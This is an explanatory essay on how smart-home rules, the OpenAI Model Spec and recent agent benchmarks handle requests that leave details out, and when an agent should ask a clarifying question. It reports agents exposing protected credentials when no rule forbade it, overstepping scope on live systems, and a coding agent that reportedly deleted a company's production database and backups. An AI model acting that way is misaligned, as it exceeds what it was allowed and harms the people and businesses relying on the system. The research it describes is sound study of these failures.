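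The other 20 participants had software that proposed repairs. In one version, they marked on a timeline when a device had done the wrong thing. In the other, the software inferred this from corrections they had made by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. Both groups did better on most tasks. However, the timeline version took more than twice as long as the ordinary menus, and the version based on corrections helped less with faults that occurred while people were asleep or out. People still confused IF with WHILE, but most sessions in which they did so now ended with a correct repair.

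In 10 of the 100 sessions with these tools, the participant still rejected every correct repair offered. One woman rejected a WHILE condition that would have kept the blind closed, because she thought it would make the blind open more often.

Finding the problem in a simulated house is harder in some ways than in a real one, because the study's participants had not chosen the devices or written the rules. But it is also easier in one way, because they knew that something was wrong and looked for it the same day. In a real house, it may be nine months before anyone sees what a rule about snow does.

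Automation rules that work individually can still cause problems when combined. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a man named Bob whose door locks at 7 pm and unlocks when he arrives home. When he comes home at 8 pm, the door unlocks and stays unlocked all night because the locking time has already passed. Bob may well believe that the 7 pm rule is protecting him. Both rules work as written, and the security flaw becomes apparent only when someone traces the evening's events in order.

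People who outgrow menus often write their rules as text instead. In *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined 190 forum discussions from 2022 in which Home Assistant users had posted rules in its text format and accepted somebody's solution. In 129 of them, the user had already written a rule and couldn't make it work. Writing text brought back accidental difficulties, and common faults included wrong quotation marks and indentation. But when Anik and colleagues ran six publicly available checking programs on the 129 faulty files, the programs detected at most 14 of the problems and fixed none. Such programs mainly check form, and a correctly formatted rule can still start at the wrong moment. The sample leaves out everyone who solved the problem alone, so it can't show how often rules fail.

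### Stating what should be true

The heating task needed two rules because each covers only one change in the weather. A user could instead state the result once and let software work out the rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, built a system that does this. Their example is a window that should be closed whenever it is raining. The obvious rule, "If it begins to rain, then close the window", fails if somebody opens the window halfway through the shower. In AutoTap, the user picks the *property* "the window should always be closed while it is raining" from a set of menus. The software translates it into a logical formula,

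G(raining → window closed)

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies". The software then looks for every change that could make the formula false and writes a rule for each one. If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window. If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

Seventy-eight people each attempted seven tasks, drawn at random from a set of 14, using either this interface or ordinary rules. On all 14 tasks, a larger share of people succeeded with properties. The difference was statistically significant for five, mostly tasks that needed more than one rule. In one of these five, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the drawstring of an open curtain. This could happen if the vacuum started while the curtain was open, or if someone opened the curtain while the vacuum was running. Fewer than 5% of people using rules covered both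 cases, while more than 55% of those using properties got the task right.

This is the best evidence that a different kind of menu can remove real mistakes, though the researchers point out limits. They based the tasks on wishes that people had expressed as properties in an earlier survey, and this choice favoured their own interface. People rated properties slightly less usable than rules, 63.2 against 70.4 on a standard scale, although the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.052). Some people also chose the wrong property, asking for the open curtain and the running vacuum to "always occur together", which would start the vacuum every time somebody opened the curtain.

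McCall and colleagues tested such properties on a larger group. Their two surveys had 447 participants, 174 of whom filled in the blanks in sentence templates, some taken from AutoTap. Success rates ranged from zero to over 90%, and depended as much on the template as on the wish. For a window that should be closed in the rain, 98% of the people who received "I [always/never] want …" completed it correctly, compared with 37% of those who received "… and … should [always/never] occur together". Nobody correctly expressed a wish for a cool bedroom at night with "Whenever … make sure that …", although that template can express it.

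The word "always" caused some of the trouble. Everyone who chose it in the "occur together" template failed, while 89% of those who chose "never" for the window succeeded. People meant "Window open and raining should never occur together." The rule "Window closed and raining should always occur together" sounds equivalent, but it also forbids a closed window on a dry day.

A property can also be clear and still leave out part of the intent. If someone burns toast on a rainy morning and opens the kitchen window to let the smoke out, AutoTap's second rule closes it at once. The user asked for the window to be closed whenever it rains, but hadn't considered needing it open to clear smoke. The ordinary, faulty rule would have left the window open.

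The surveys by McCall and colleagues suggest that such unstated conditions are common. In a smart home, 92% of participants considered safety important and 84% considered privacy important. But when participants in the first survey described what their automations were for, or would be for, 69% mentioned comfort and convenience, and fewer than 6% mentioned safety or privacy. McCall and colleagues conclude that people want a safe and private home as a matter of course, and write rules about other things.

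### What software can catch

Some mistakes are visible in the rule itself. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019) checked whether eight commercial products, as of January 2019, let users make nine kinds of mistake identified in earlier research (*Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*). Only two products, Stringify and SmartRules, actively prevented any of them. They refused rules that joined two events, such as arriving at work and the clock reaching nine, and rules that joined two states. Several others avoided these mistakes only because they allowed a single trigger. All eight let users turn something on and forget to turn it off.

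Software could easily detect a missing "off" rule, but not whether the user forgot it. Someone might want a rule to turn on the hall light at six but prefer to turn it off by hand on the way to bed, so the software can only ask. Other omissions can't be detected from the rules themselves. Palekar and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light" and then comes home from a late night out to a dark porch. The user should have added "and I am home", but the shorter rule is complete and sensible, and some households want exactly that. Palekar and colleagues suggest comparing a user's rules with those of many other users and pointing out what others usually include. That would give the software a rough version of the listener's knowledge of what people tend to want in a given situation.

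Three of the eight products, Microsoft Flow, Zapier and automate.io, connected online services such as email instead of household devices. *Workflow builders* like these use the same triggers and actions for office work, and all three allowed most of the same mistakes. An action in one rule can set off another rule, or the same one again. For example, a rule that emails its owner a copy of every new message can keep triggering itself, because each copy is also a new message. A rule can also send information to the wrong people, for example by posting the contents of a private message publicly. Software can trace where the message goes, but whether it should go there depends on what the owner wants.

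Office workers also differ in what they want automated. *Trace2TAP* describes a system that writes rules from a log of what people do by hand. In a field study in seven offices, its users had different priorities and sometimes chose rules that scored worse on the usual measures of accuracy.

A language model can make some of the decisions in a workflow. An ordinary rule that forwards an email to someone's phone if the subject line contains "URGENT" would miss a message that says the server room is flooding, and forward one that says "URGENT: sale ends tonight". A model that processes the whole message could get both right. But it would also have to decide whether to forward a colleague's request for a reply by Friday, which depends on the colleague, the week and how much the phone's owner minds being disturbed.

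### Telling the house out loud

Voice assistants remove the need for menus too. In the surveys by McCall and colleagues, 86% of participants owned or used a voice assistant, while 50% owned or used smart lights and 14% smart thermostats. Amazon and Google have rebuilt their assistants on language models, under the names Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, so people no longer need to learn set phrases.

This changes little for a command such as "turn on the kitchen light", which names one device and one action, because older assistants could already match it to a fixed pattern. The gain should be larger for standing instructions. If a person says "keep the heating off unless it's below 40 outside, and then set it to 72", a model that writes code well should produce both the rule that turns the heating on and the rule that turns it off, since the sentence implies when each applies. Only six of Huang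 and Cakmak's 42 participants produced both rules with menus.

The snow rule is different because its wording doesn't show which reading the user meant. An assistant that always chose the most popular reading would have satisfied 20 of the 42 people. It could do better if it knew the household, or if it told the user what it had decided: "I'll set the heating to 75 when it starts snowing and leave it there until you change it." The user could then check both of the decisions the rule left open in a few seconds. If the assistant only says "OK", the user has even less to check than someone using menus, who can at least look up the rule.

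Speech also doesn't help people work out what to ask for. Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs*, gave families programmable smart-home kits and evaluated their experiences after six weeks. Even with a great deal of help from the researchers, the families found it difficult to identify anything they needed to automate except social needs, which came up in every family. People in a shared home often have to live with rules that someone else set up. For example, a parent's sensible heating rule may leave a teenager cold.

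## What do language models do when a request leaves something out?

Older voice assistants rejected any sentence that matched none of their patterns, but language models rarely reject a sentence this way. If someone tells a model to "sort out the heating for the weekend", it will usually answer or act, even though the request doesn't say which rooms to heat, what temperature to set or whether anyone will be at home. To fill in those details, the model can draw on what it learned from text and from people's ratings of its answers, and on any information it has about the situation when the request arrives.

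### Where a reading comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This text includes many requests and people's responses to them, such as forum questions with their answers and bug reports with their fixes. From these examples, the model learns conventions, such as keeping one copy of each item when asked to remove duplicates, although nobody programs the listener's formula into it.

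Developers then adjust the model with human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Suppose nine out of ten raters take "remove duplicates from this list" to mean keeping one copy of each item. A finished program gives those nine what they wanted, while the question "Do you want to keep one copy or none?" gives them a little extra work. Ratings like these would teach the model to write the program without asking, so the tenth person would get the wrong program without warning. Developers can also reward a model for asking, but they have to do so deliberately.

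The remaining source of missing information is the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its context and runs its tool calls. When a programmer types "fix the failing test", the harness may add the project's files, the error message and the team's standing instructions. In a chat product, it may add notes from earlier conversations. Training teaches a model general facts, such as that pipes can freeze, but details about a particular house reach it only through the harness.

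That context can shrink without the user noticing. OpenAI (2025) explains in its published rules for its models that when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. A user who said early on that the guest room must stay warm may assume 200 messages later that the condition still applies, without knowing whether the model still has that message.

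Agents also make mistakes with clear requests. She and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asks it to request $30 from him. The user left nothing out, and a better model would get this right.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, lists misunderstood tasks among the main risks of AI systems. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under the spec, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

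The same version supplies many defaults. Hints as well as explicit instructions can override the weakest, called guidelines. For instance, a model should normally avoid swearing, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing. OpenAI says it writes such defaults down because a model would be less predictable if it had to work out from general principles each time whether, for example, someone who asks for code also wants an explanation.

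OpenAI puts more weight on proceeding with the task when a model works as an agent. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, says such a model should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling the side effects of its actions.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must do more than interpret specific instructions, because they increasingly face situations those instructions don't address. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what someone intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also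 removed most of its detailed style rules and left more of those choices to users' preferences, as KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

The changes may be smaller than they sound. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

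That complaint matters a lot for unclear requests. "Clean up my desktop" clearly doesn't mean "delete everything", but it's much less clear whether the assistant may move old files into a new folder. One user would welcome that, and another would hate it because they find things by where they left them. The words "as appropriate" in the rule for handling open decisions don't settle this.

A published rule also describes only the behaviour a company aims for. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick points out that the company still acknowledges this. To find out what models do, researchers have to remove information from requests and see how the models respond.

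### Taking one thing away at a time

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote ambiguous and incomplete requests for 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio and setting the permissions on a shared folder. They began with a full version of each request and divided it into the goal (what result the user wants), the context (which files, tools and other inputs to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). Then they wrote six weaker versions, three that each made one of these parts ambiguous and three that each left one out.

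In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. With an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. With a missing goal, it gives only the file's location and what to stay away from. In another task, a sales report, the full request identifies the authoritative data and shows the format for submitting the result. With ambiguous context, the agent has to choose among "available task sources". With missing context, the request also omits how to submit the report.

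The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw) and tried every version three times in each. That makes 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each version. A run counted as a success only if software checks found that the agent had completed the task and complied with the constraints in the full request.

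| What the request lacked | Completed (%) | Complied (%) | Succeeded (%) | Agent asked a question (%) | Estimated success if users had answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
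| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The 12.5% success rate for missing goals is understandable, because nobody could tell from a file's location that its owner wants the lines counted. A competent stranger would have to ask, and asking could not lead to success here because nobody answered the agents' questions. In 80% of these runs, the agent neither finished the task nor broke a rule, and some of those agents had sensibly stopped to ask what to do. Agents asked for the missing goal in only 31.8% of the runs, which is more worrying than the low success rate.

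The scoring was also strict in requiring an agent to follow certain steps as well as produce the right result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a report on website traffic that passed the checks on its output. The run still counted as incomplete because the agent had not listed the available tools first and had opened a different dashboard.

Agents succeed less consistently when the goal is ambiguous. With full information, 85.0% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded in at least one of three runs, and 67.0% succeeded in all three. So about four in five of those that succeeded at least once did so every time. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%, or about one in four. A user who repeats an ambiguous request may therefore get a different result, and one success is weak evidence that the agent understood the request.

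Agents processed the most tokens (words or pieces of words) when the context was ambiguous, averaging 181,100 compared with 106,900 when they had full information. Huang and colleagues think the agents probably used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. This additional work didn't make up for the missing sentence.

Models that did well on complete tasks did not necessarily do well when information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information, about 84% and 82%, but the lowest averages across the six weaker versions, 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on those versions, 24.8%. The order of the models stays the same in the researchers' estimates of what would have happened if the models' questions had been answered, so unanswered questions don't explain why the GPT models ranked lowest.

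The harness also mattered, and its effect varied by model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on the weaker versions by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The best of the 20 combinations was GLM-5.3 in NanoBot, at 30.6%, although NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses.

Huang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, a newer model they used to polish their text. It may well guess missing details better than the five models they tested, but their results give no reason to assume that a model with higher scores on fully described tasks will also guess better.

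### The rule nobody stated

When the constraints were missing (bottom row of the table), agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with full information, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. Taken at face value, this would mean that agents always break a rule unless somebody states it.

The meeting task shows why that goes too far. An agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. One of its tools fetches a "validation packet". The full request forbids the agent to open it, and the tool's description warns that the packet "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". The version with missing constraints omits the prohibition, and the description says only that the tool gets the complete validation packet for this task. This version of the request also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful"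 before it finishes.

An agent that opens the packet is following that suggestion, as most new employees would if they found the same note on their desk. Huang and colleagues left out a rule here and also encouraged the agent to break it. Their instructions for writing these versions permit such encouragement in general, so the meeting task is probably not the only one that includes it. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how often agents break rules that a sensible person would have guessed.

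Two other features of the experiment matter less. The researchers stopped every run after 300 seconds, but only 136 of the 2,880 runs hit that limit, and the success rate is still 0.0% when those runs are excluded. Nobody answered the agents' questions, but agents asked one in only 4.9% of these runs, and Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised the success rate to only 3.2%.

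The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test. In the meeting task, the agent still may not retrieve material that clearly contains credentials or secrets, and it must decide whether it needs a certain "readiness profile". The tools' descriptions make both the profile and the packet sound like part of the submission. A careful reader would notice the tension and check. Across all tasks, agents complied in 46.6% of runs and asked in 5.8%.

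Agents almost always obeyed the rules they were given, complying in 98.7% of runs with full information, but they showed very little caution of their own. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, on 33 tasks where the forbidden tools were available in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full information, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing ones. It didn't need the data, since agents with the full request completed such tasks without it. A cautious worker might have left the packet alone because the meeting could be scheduled without it.

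Agents asked far less often when the constraints were missing than when the goal was, which may matter even more. An agent that lacks a goal has no clear next step, so it is likely to detect the problem, but one that lacks only a constraint can finish the task and report success. People who left out the rule that turns the heating off were in the same position.

### What the questions were worth

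A question that the machine puts to the user to settle an open decision before acting is a *clarification request*. Since nobody replied to the agents' requests in AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average result on the full version of the same task:

estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

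Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the agent's success rate with full information. If an agent succeeded in two of its three runs with the full request, a run in which it stopped to ask counts as two thirds of a success instead of a failure.

On this estimate, a missing goal becomes less harmful than an ambiguous one. Success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is ambiguous. An agent given no goal is more likely to stop and ask than one given "a suitable summary", which has enough to start work on the wrong thing. Someone available to answer questions might do better to leave something out than to describe it vaguely.

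The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing from the request, including things the agent didn't ask about, and that the agent then works as if it had known all along. It also leaves out any damage the agent did before it asked. Huang and colleagues mention another 2026 benchmark, LHAW, which similarly removes information from long tasks but gives agents a tool for asking the user, so it can test the exchange between them.

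Even with those generous assumptions, every estimate is less than half of the 76.5% that agents achieved with full information, mainly because the agents seldom asked questions. How often they asked depended heavily on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with weakened requests, while agents in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

### The right action on the wrong thing

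Vague requests are more dangerous when an agent can change a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Its 69 tasks include deleting old branches of a project, restarting a service and silencing a known alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the way a real tool behaves.

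Each task had 32 versions of the request, with everything else kept the same. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action and how clearly they identified the object, with four levels of clarity for each. The clearest named one specific object, while the vaguest used phrases such as "the old one" when several objects fitted. The action also took place either somewhere contained or on a shared, live system where a mistake would spread. Agents could act without asking permission. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

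The table covers only the runs in which an agent acted, and combines all the agents.

| What varied | Clearest version: right thing and nothing more (%) | Vaguest version: right thing and nothing more (%) | Clearest version: changed a wrong object (%) | Vaguest version: changed a wrong object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 67.9 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 75.1 |
| The action | 50.9 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 50.4 |

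Requests that left the object unclear led to much more harm than requests that left the action unclear. If a request names a particular temporary branch, an agent can often work out from even a vague remark that the user wants it deleted. But if five branches look old and the user meant one of them, the agent may find nothing in the project to show which one. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate and went ahead without checking.

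Agents acted almost as often when more was at stake, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones. They did worst on tasks where one setting can affect many things at once. On infrastructure and monitoring tasks, they went beyond the scope of the request in 77.2% of runs, compared with 14.4% for tasks such as closing or reassigning items on a to-do list. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert may change a setting that silences others too.

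Ji and colleagues also ran the same model, which they call Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses. It asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it. In OpenCode, the model more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run, without finishing the work or asking a question.

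The model asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, but it didn't make fewer mistakes. It changed a wrong object or went too far in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. Its rate of safe successes was also lower in Codex, at 15.5% against 25.3%. In Codex, it evidently often asked when it could have acted correctly, and still guessed in many cases where it should have asked. A user's answers might have turned some of the questions into successes, but they couldn't have prevented the mistakes the model made without asking.

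Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Only one of the 32 versions of each request was fully explicit, the agents ran without the confirmation step that many companies would require, and the models were fairly small or old, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures are better evidence of which gaps in a request do the most damage, because the tasks stayed the same while the wording changed.

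Ji and colleagues describe a real case from 2026 that resembles their experiment. A coding agent was reportedly working for a company called PocketOS on a task in its staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's main database and its backups, which disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. According to Ji and colleagues, the instruction didn't enforce the limit to staging. Whoever gave the task probably saw no need to mention the limit, since hardly anyone would think of deleting live data as part of a test.

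Better wording might have prevented this, but so might denying the agent access to the live database, since it then couldn't have deleted the database whatever the instruction left out.

### Well-sourced answers to a different question

A research report that answers the wrong question can look good, so the mistake is harder to notice than a deleted database. *Deep research agents* search the web, read what they find and write long answers with citations. People often use them for subjects they don't know well, so they may not know which details matter or what the technical terms are.

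Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* by studying omissions in real questions. Three junior researchers used one of these agents in their own work for two weeks and rewrote their question whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final question included something missing from the first. The first version left out the scope, such as a period, place or group of people, in 45% of these cases, a precise term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some first versions left out more than one of these.

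The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A separate model graded every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. Removing all three kinds of information lowered average scores by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Leaving out scope or a technical term usually lowered scores more than leaving out a preference.

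One question was about the benefits and risks of nebulised tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about people who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. Other omissions make no difference, as with the porch light. When "moderate-to-severe" was removed from another question's description of a skin disease, the answer still got a perfect score because it covered severe cases anyway.

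Like the agents in AM-Bench, these agents were unfairly graded on details they had never seen. An agent could not have guessed the detail about the tonsils, but it could have noticed that the drug has several uses and asked which one the user had in mind. Depending on the agent, benchmark and kind of omission, between 46.7% and 97.4% of answers showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. In every group, agents asked about the gap at most 18.1% of the time.

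Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in each of the agents' searches came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found. When the question left out its scope, more of the words came from none of these, so the model had probably supplied them from what it learned in training. When the question left out all three kinds of information, the agents also jumped between topics more and narrowed their searches less.

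The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not fall significantly, even for the vaguest questions, so users got no warning from the citations. (For DR Tulu, that share was only about half to begin with.) Someone who checks the sources of the report on tranexamic acid may find that they are real and support its claims. To see that the report is about the wrong patients, the reader has to know that evidence about lungs may not apply to tonsils. This is the gulf of evaluation again, and it is widest for the beginners who were most likely to leave out the detail.

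Some agents stated an assumption and answered on that basis. In three of the four kinds of weakened question, these answers lost more of their score than answers from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the larger loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice large gaps, where any guess is more likely to be wrong. The scores also don't measure a benefit of stating the assumption, which is that a user who reads "I have assumed that you mean bleeding from the lungs" can correct it straight away.

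## When should a machine ask before acting?

A machine should ask when a wrong guess would, on average, cost the user more than answering a question. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's default is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of the question, which includes the interruption as well as the time it takes to answer. A machine that guesses is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so guessing costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If an answer would settle the matter, the machine should ask when

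(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which sales region a report should cover. Redoing the report for another region would take the user 30 minutes, and answering a question would take one. Guessing would lose the user 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. Suppose it is also 99% sure that the user wants a PDF, and changing the format later would take 5 minutes. Guessing the format would lose the user an average of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 minutes, or three seconds, so the assistant should make a PDF without spending a minute of the user's time on a question.

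Rearranging the rule shows that a machine can skip the question once its confidence reaches 1 − *c*/*L*, which is about 97% for the region and 80% for the format.

This figure is close to 100% when an action is irreversible. If an assistant is 99% sure that nobody needs an old folder, but the folder has no backup and would take 200 hours to recreate, then *L* is 12,000 minutes and guessing loses two hours of work on average. The assistant would have to be more than 99.99% sure to delete the folder without asking. If the folder holds family photographs that nobody could recreate, hardly any level of confidence is enough. But the assistant could reduce *L* by moving the folder to a bin that keeps files for 30 days. A mistake would then take a couple of minutes to fix, so asking would no longer be worthwhile, provided that the user notices the mistake in time.

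The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the *value of information*. In the general version, the machine finds the best action for each possible answer, averages the values of those actions, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. If the difference outweighs the inconvenience of asking, the machine asks.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation in two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, diagnosing one of 15 illnesses earned 10, and each question took off a small fraction of a point. The researchers compared the method with an agent that kept asking until it was 90% confident, whatever the stakes. In one animal game, the agent using the calculation guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, and the 90% agent gave the same answer after 17. In one medical game,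 the 90% agent stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the other asked 13.

Those two games make the method look more sparing with questions than it was. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it asked an average of 11.5 questions about each animal, compared with 8.5 for the 90% agent. It did better overall because it was right in 74% of the animal games, compared with 59% for the 90% agent.

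### Noticing the choice and judging the odds

A machine can't apply the rule to a choice it hasn't detected. This is a serious limit, since the agents in AM-Bench hardly ever asked when only a constraint was missing.

The machine also needs a good estimate of *p*. If the assistant with the sales report estimates a 99% chance that it has the right region when the real chance is 90%, it will expect a guess to lose an average of 18 seconds instead of three minutes, and won't ask. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for illnesses, where mistakes do more harm. Poor estimates can also lead to too many questions. With a penalty of 0.2 points per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 using the method, although it could have scored 0 by never asking.

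### Questions that users can answer

Even a well-timed question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, using reports of faults in real software. They began with 112 reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories. Implementation details, such as which function to change, were missing from 37% of the reports, external references from 15%, steps for reproducing the fault from 12%, and software versions from 3%. For the other two categories, the paper's table gives 65% for error information (what went wrong) and 33% for expected behaviour (what should have happened), but its text swaps the two figures.

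The researchers then removed information from complete reports and gave both versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information appeared to matter most, although the estimates for the categories overlap too much to rank them firmly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people most often leave out is not the information agents most need. That conclusion holds only if the figures in the text are correct. If the table is right, people leave out error information most often, and leaving it out also does the most harm.

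A question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. A request to share the error log usually met this test, while "What is the middleware execution order?" didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for a small amount of something the user could see, copy or run. The test is approximate, because a real user might look up a software version that the report never mentioned.

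They used these findings to train a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before the coding agent began. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete report. The table shows the results for 250 tasks.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task | Answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
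| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6 | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions, which is the more important difference. One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked for part of an intermediate file and an explanation of how the typesetting program had produced the spaces, which few people reporting a fault could supply.

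Asking more questions did not reliably solve more tasks. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think useless exchanges clutter the information the agent works with. When they trained a version of CLARITI without rewarding answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Clutter probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 nano raised success to 29.6% with about the same share of answerable questions.

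The decision rule can account for this. If the user can answer only a fraction *r* of such questions, asking saves *r* × (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. For the sales report, a question that users can always answer saves three minutes. If they could answer only 37% of the time, as with GPT-5's questions, asking would save about 1.1 minutes, barely more than the time it takes.

### Choosing the most informative question

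Once a machine has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to prefer questions with a high *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal:

gain = *H*(goal) − average of *H*(goal | answer)

Here *H* is the uncertainty in bits. If *n* goals are equally likely, *H* is log₂ *n*, so four goals give two bits and a single remaining goal gives none.

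Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant, "I want to return the shirt." The customer has bought four shirts, two blue, one green and one white, and could equally well mean any of them. The assistant can work out the gain from asking "What colour is it?" in four steps:

1. Four equally likely shirts give an uncertainty of two bits.
2. The answer will be "blue" with probability 1/2, "green" with probability 1/4 and "white" with probability 1/4.
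3. "Blue" leaves two shirts, or one bit. "Green" and "white" leave one shirt, or no uncertainty.
4. The average left over is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1.5 bits.

The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Question | Uncertainty left on average (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is it? | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Is it blue? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Is it green? | 1.19 | 0.81 |
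| Did you buy it from us? | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The assistant should therefore ask about the colour, and will need a second question only if the shirt is blue.

Most requests have far too many possible goals and answers to list. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a model with simulated users whose goals they knew. After each exchange, they measured how much the model's probability for a written description of the user's goal had risen. If the customer wants to return one of the blue shirts, the answer "blue" raises the probability of the correct description from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of one bit. Asking nothing scores zero, and a distracting exchange can score less than zero, so the model can learn when not to ask. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise the model could have earned the same reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

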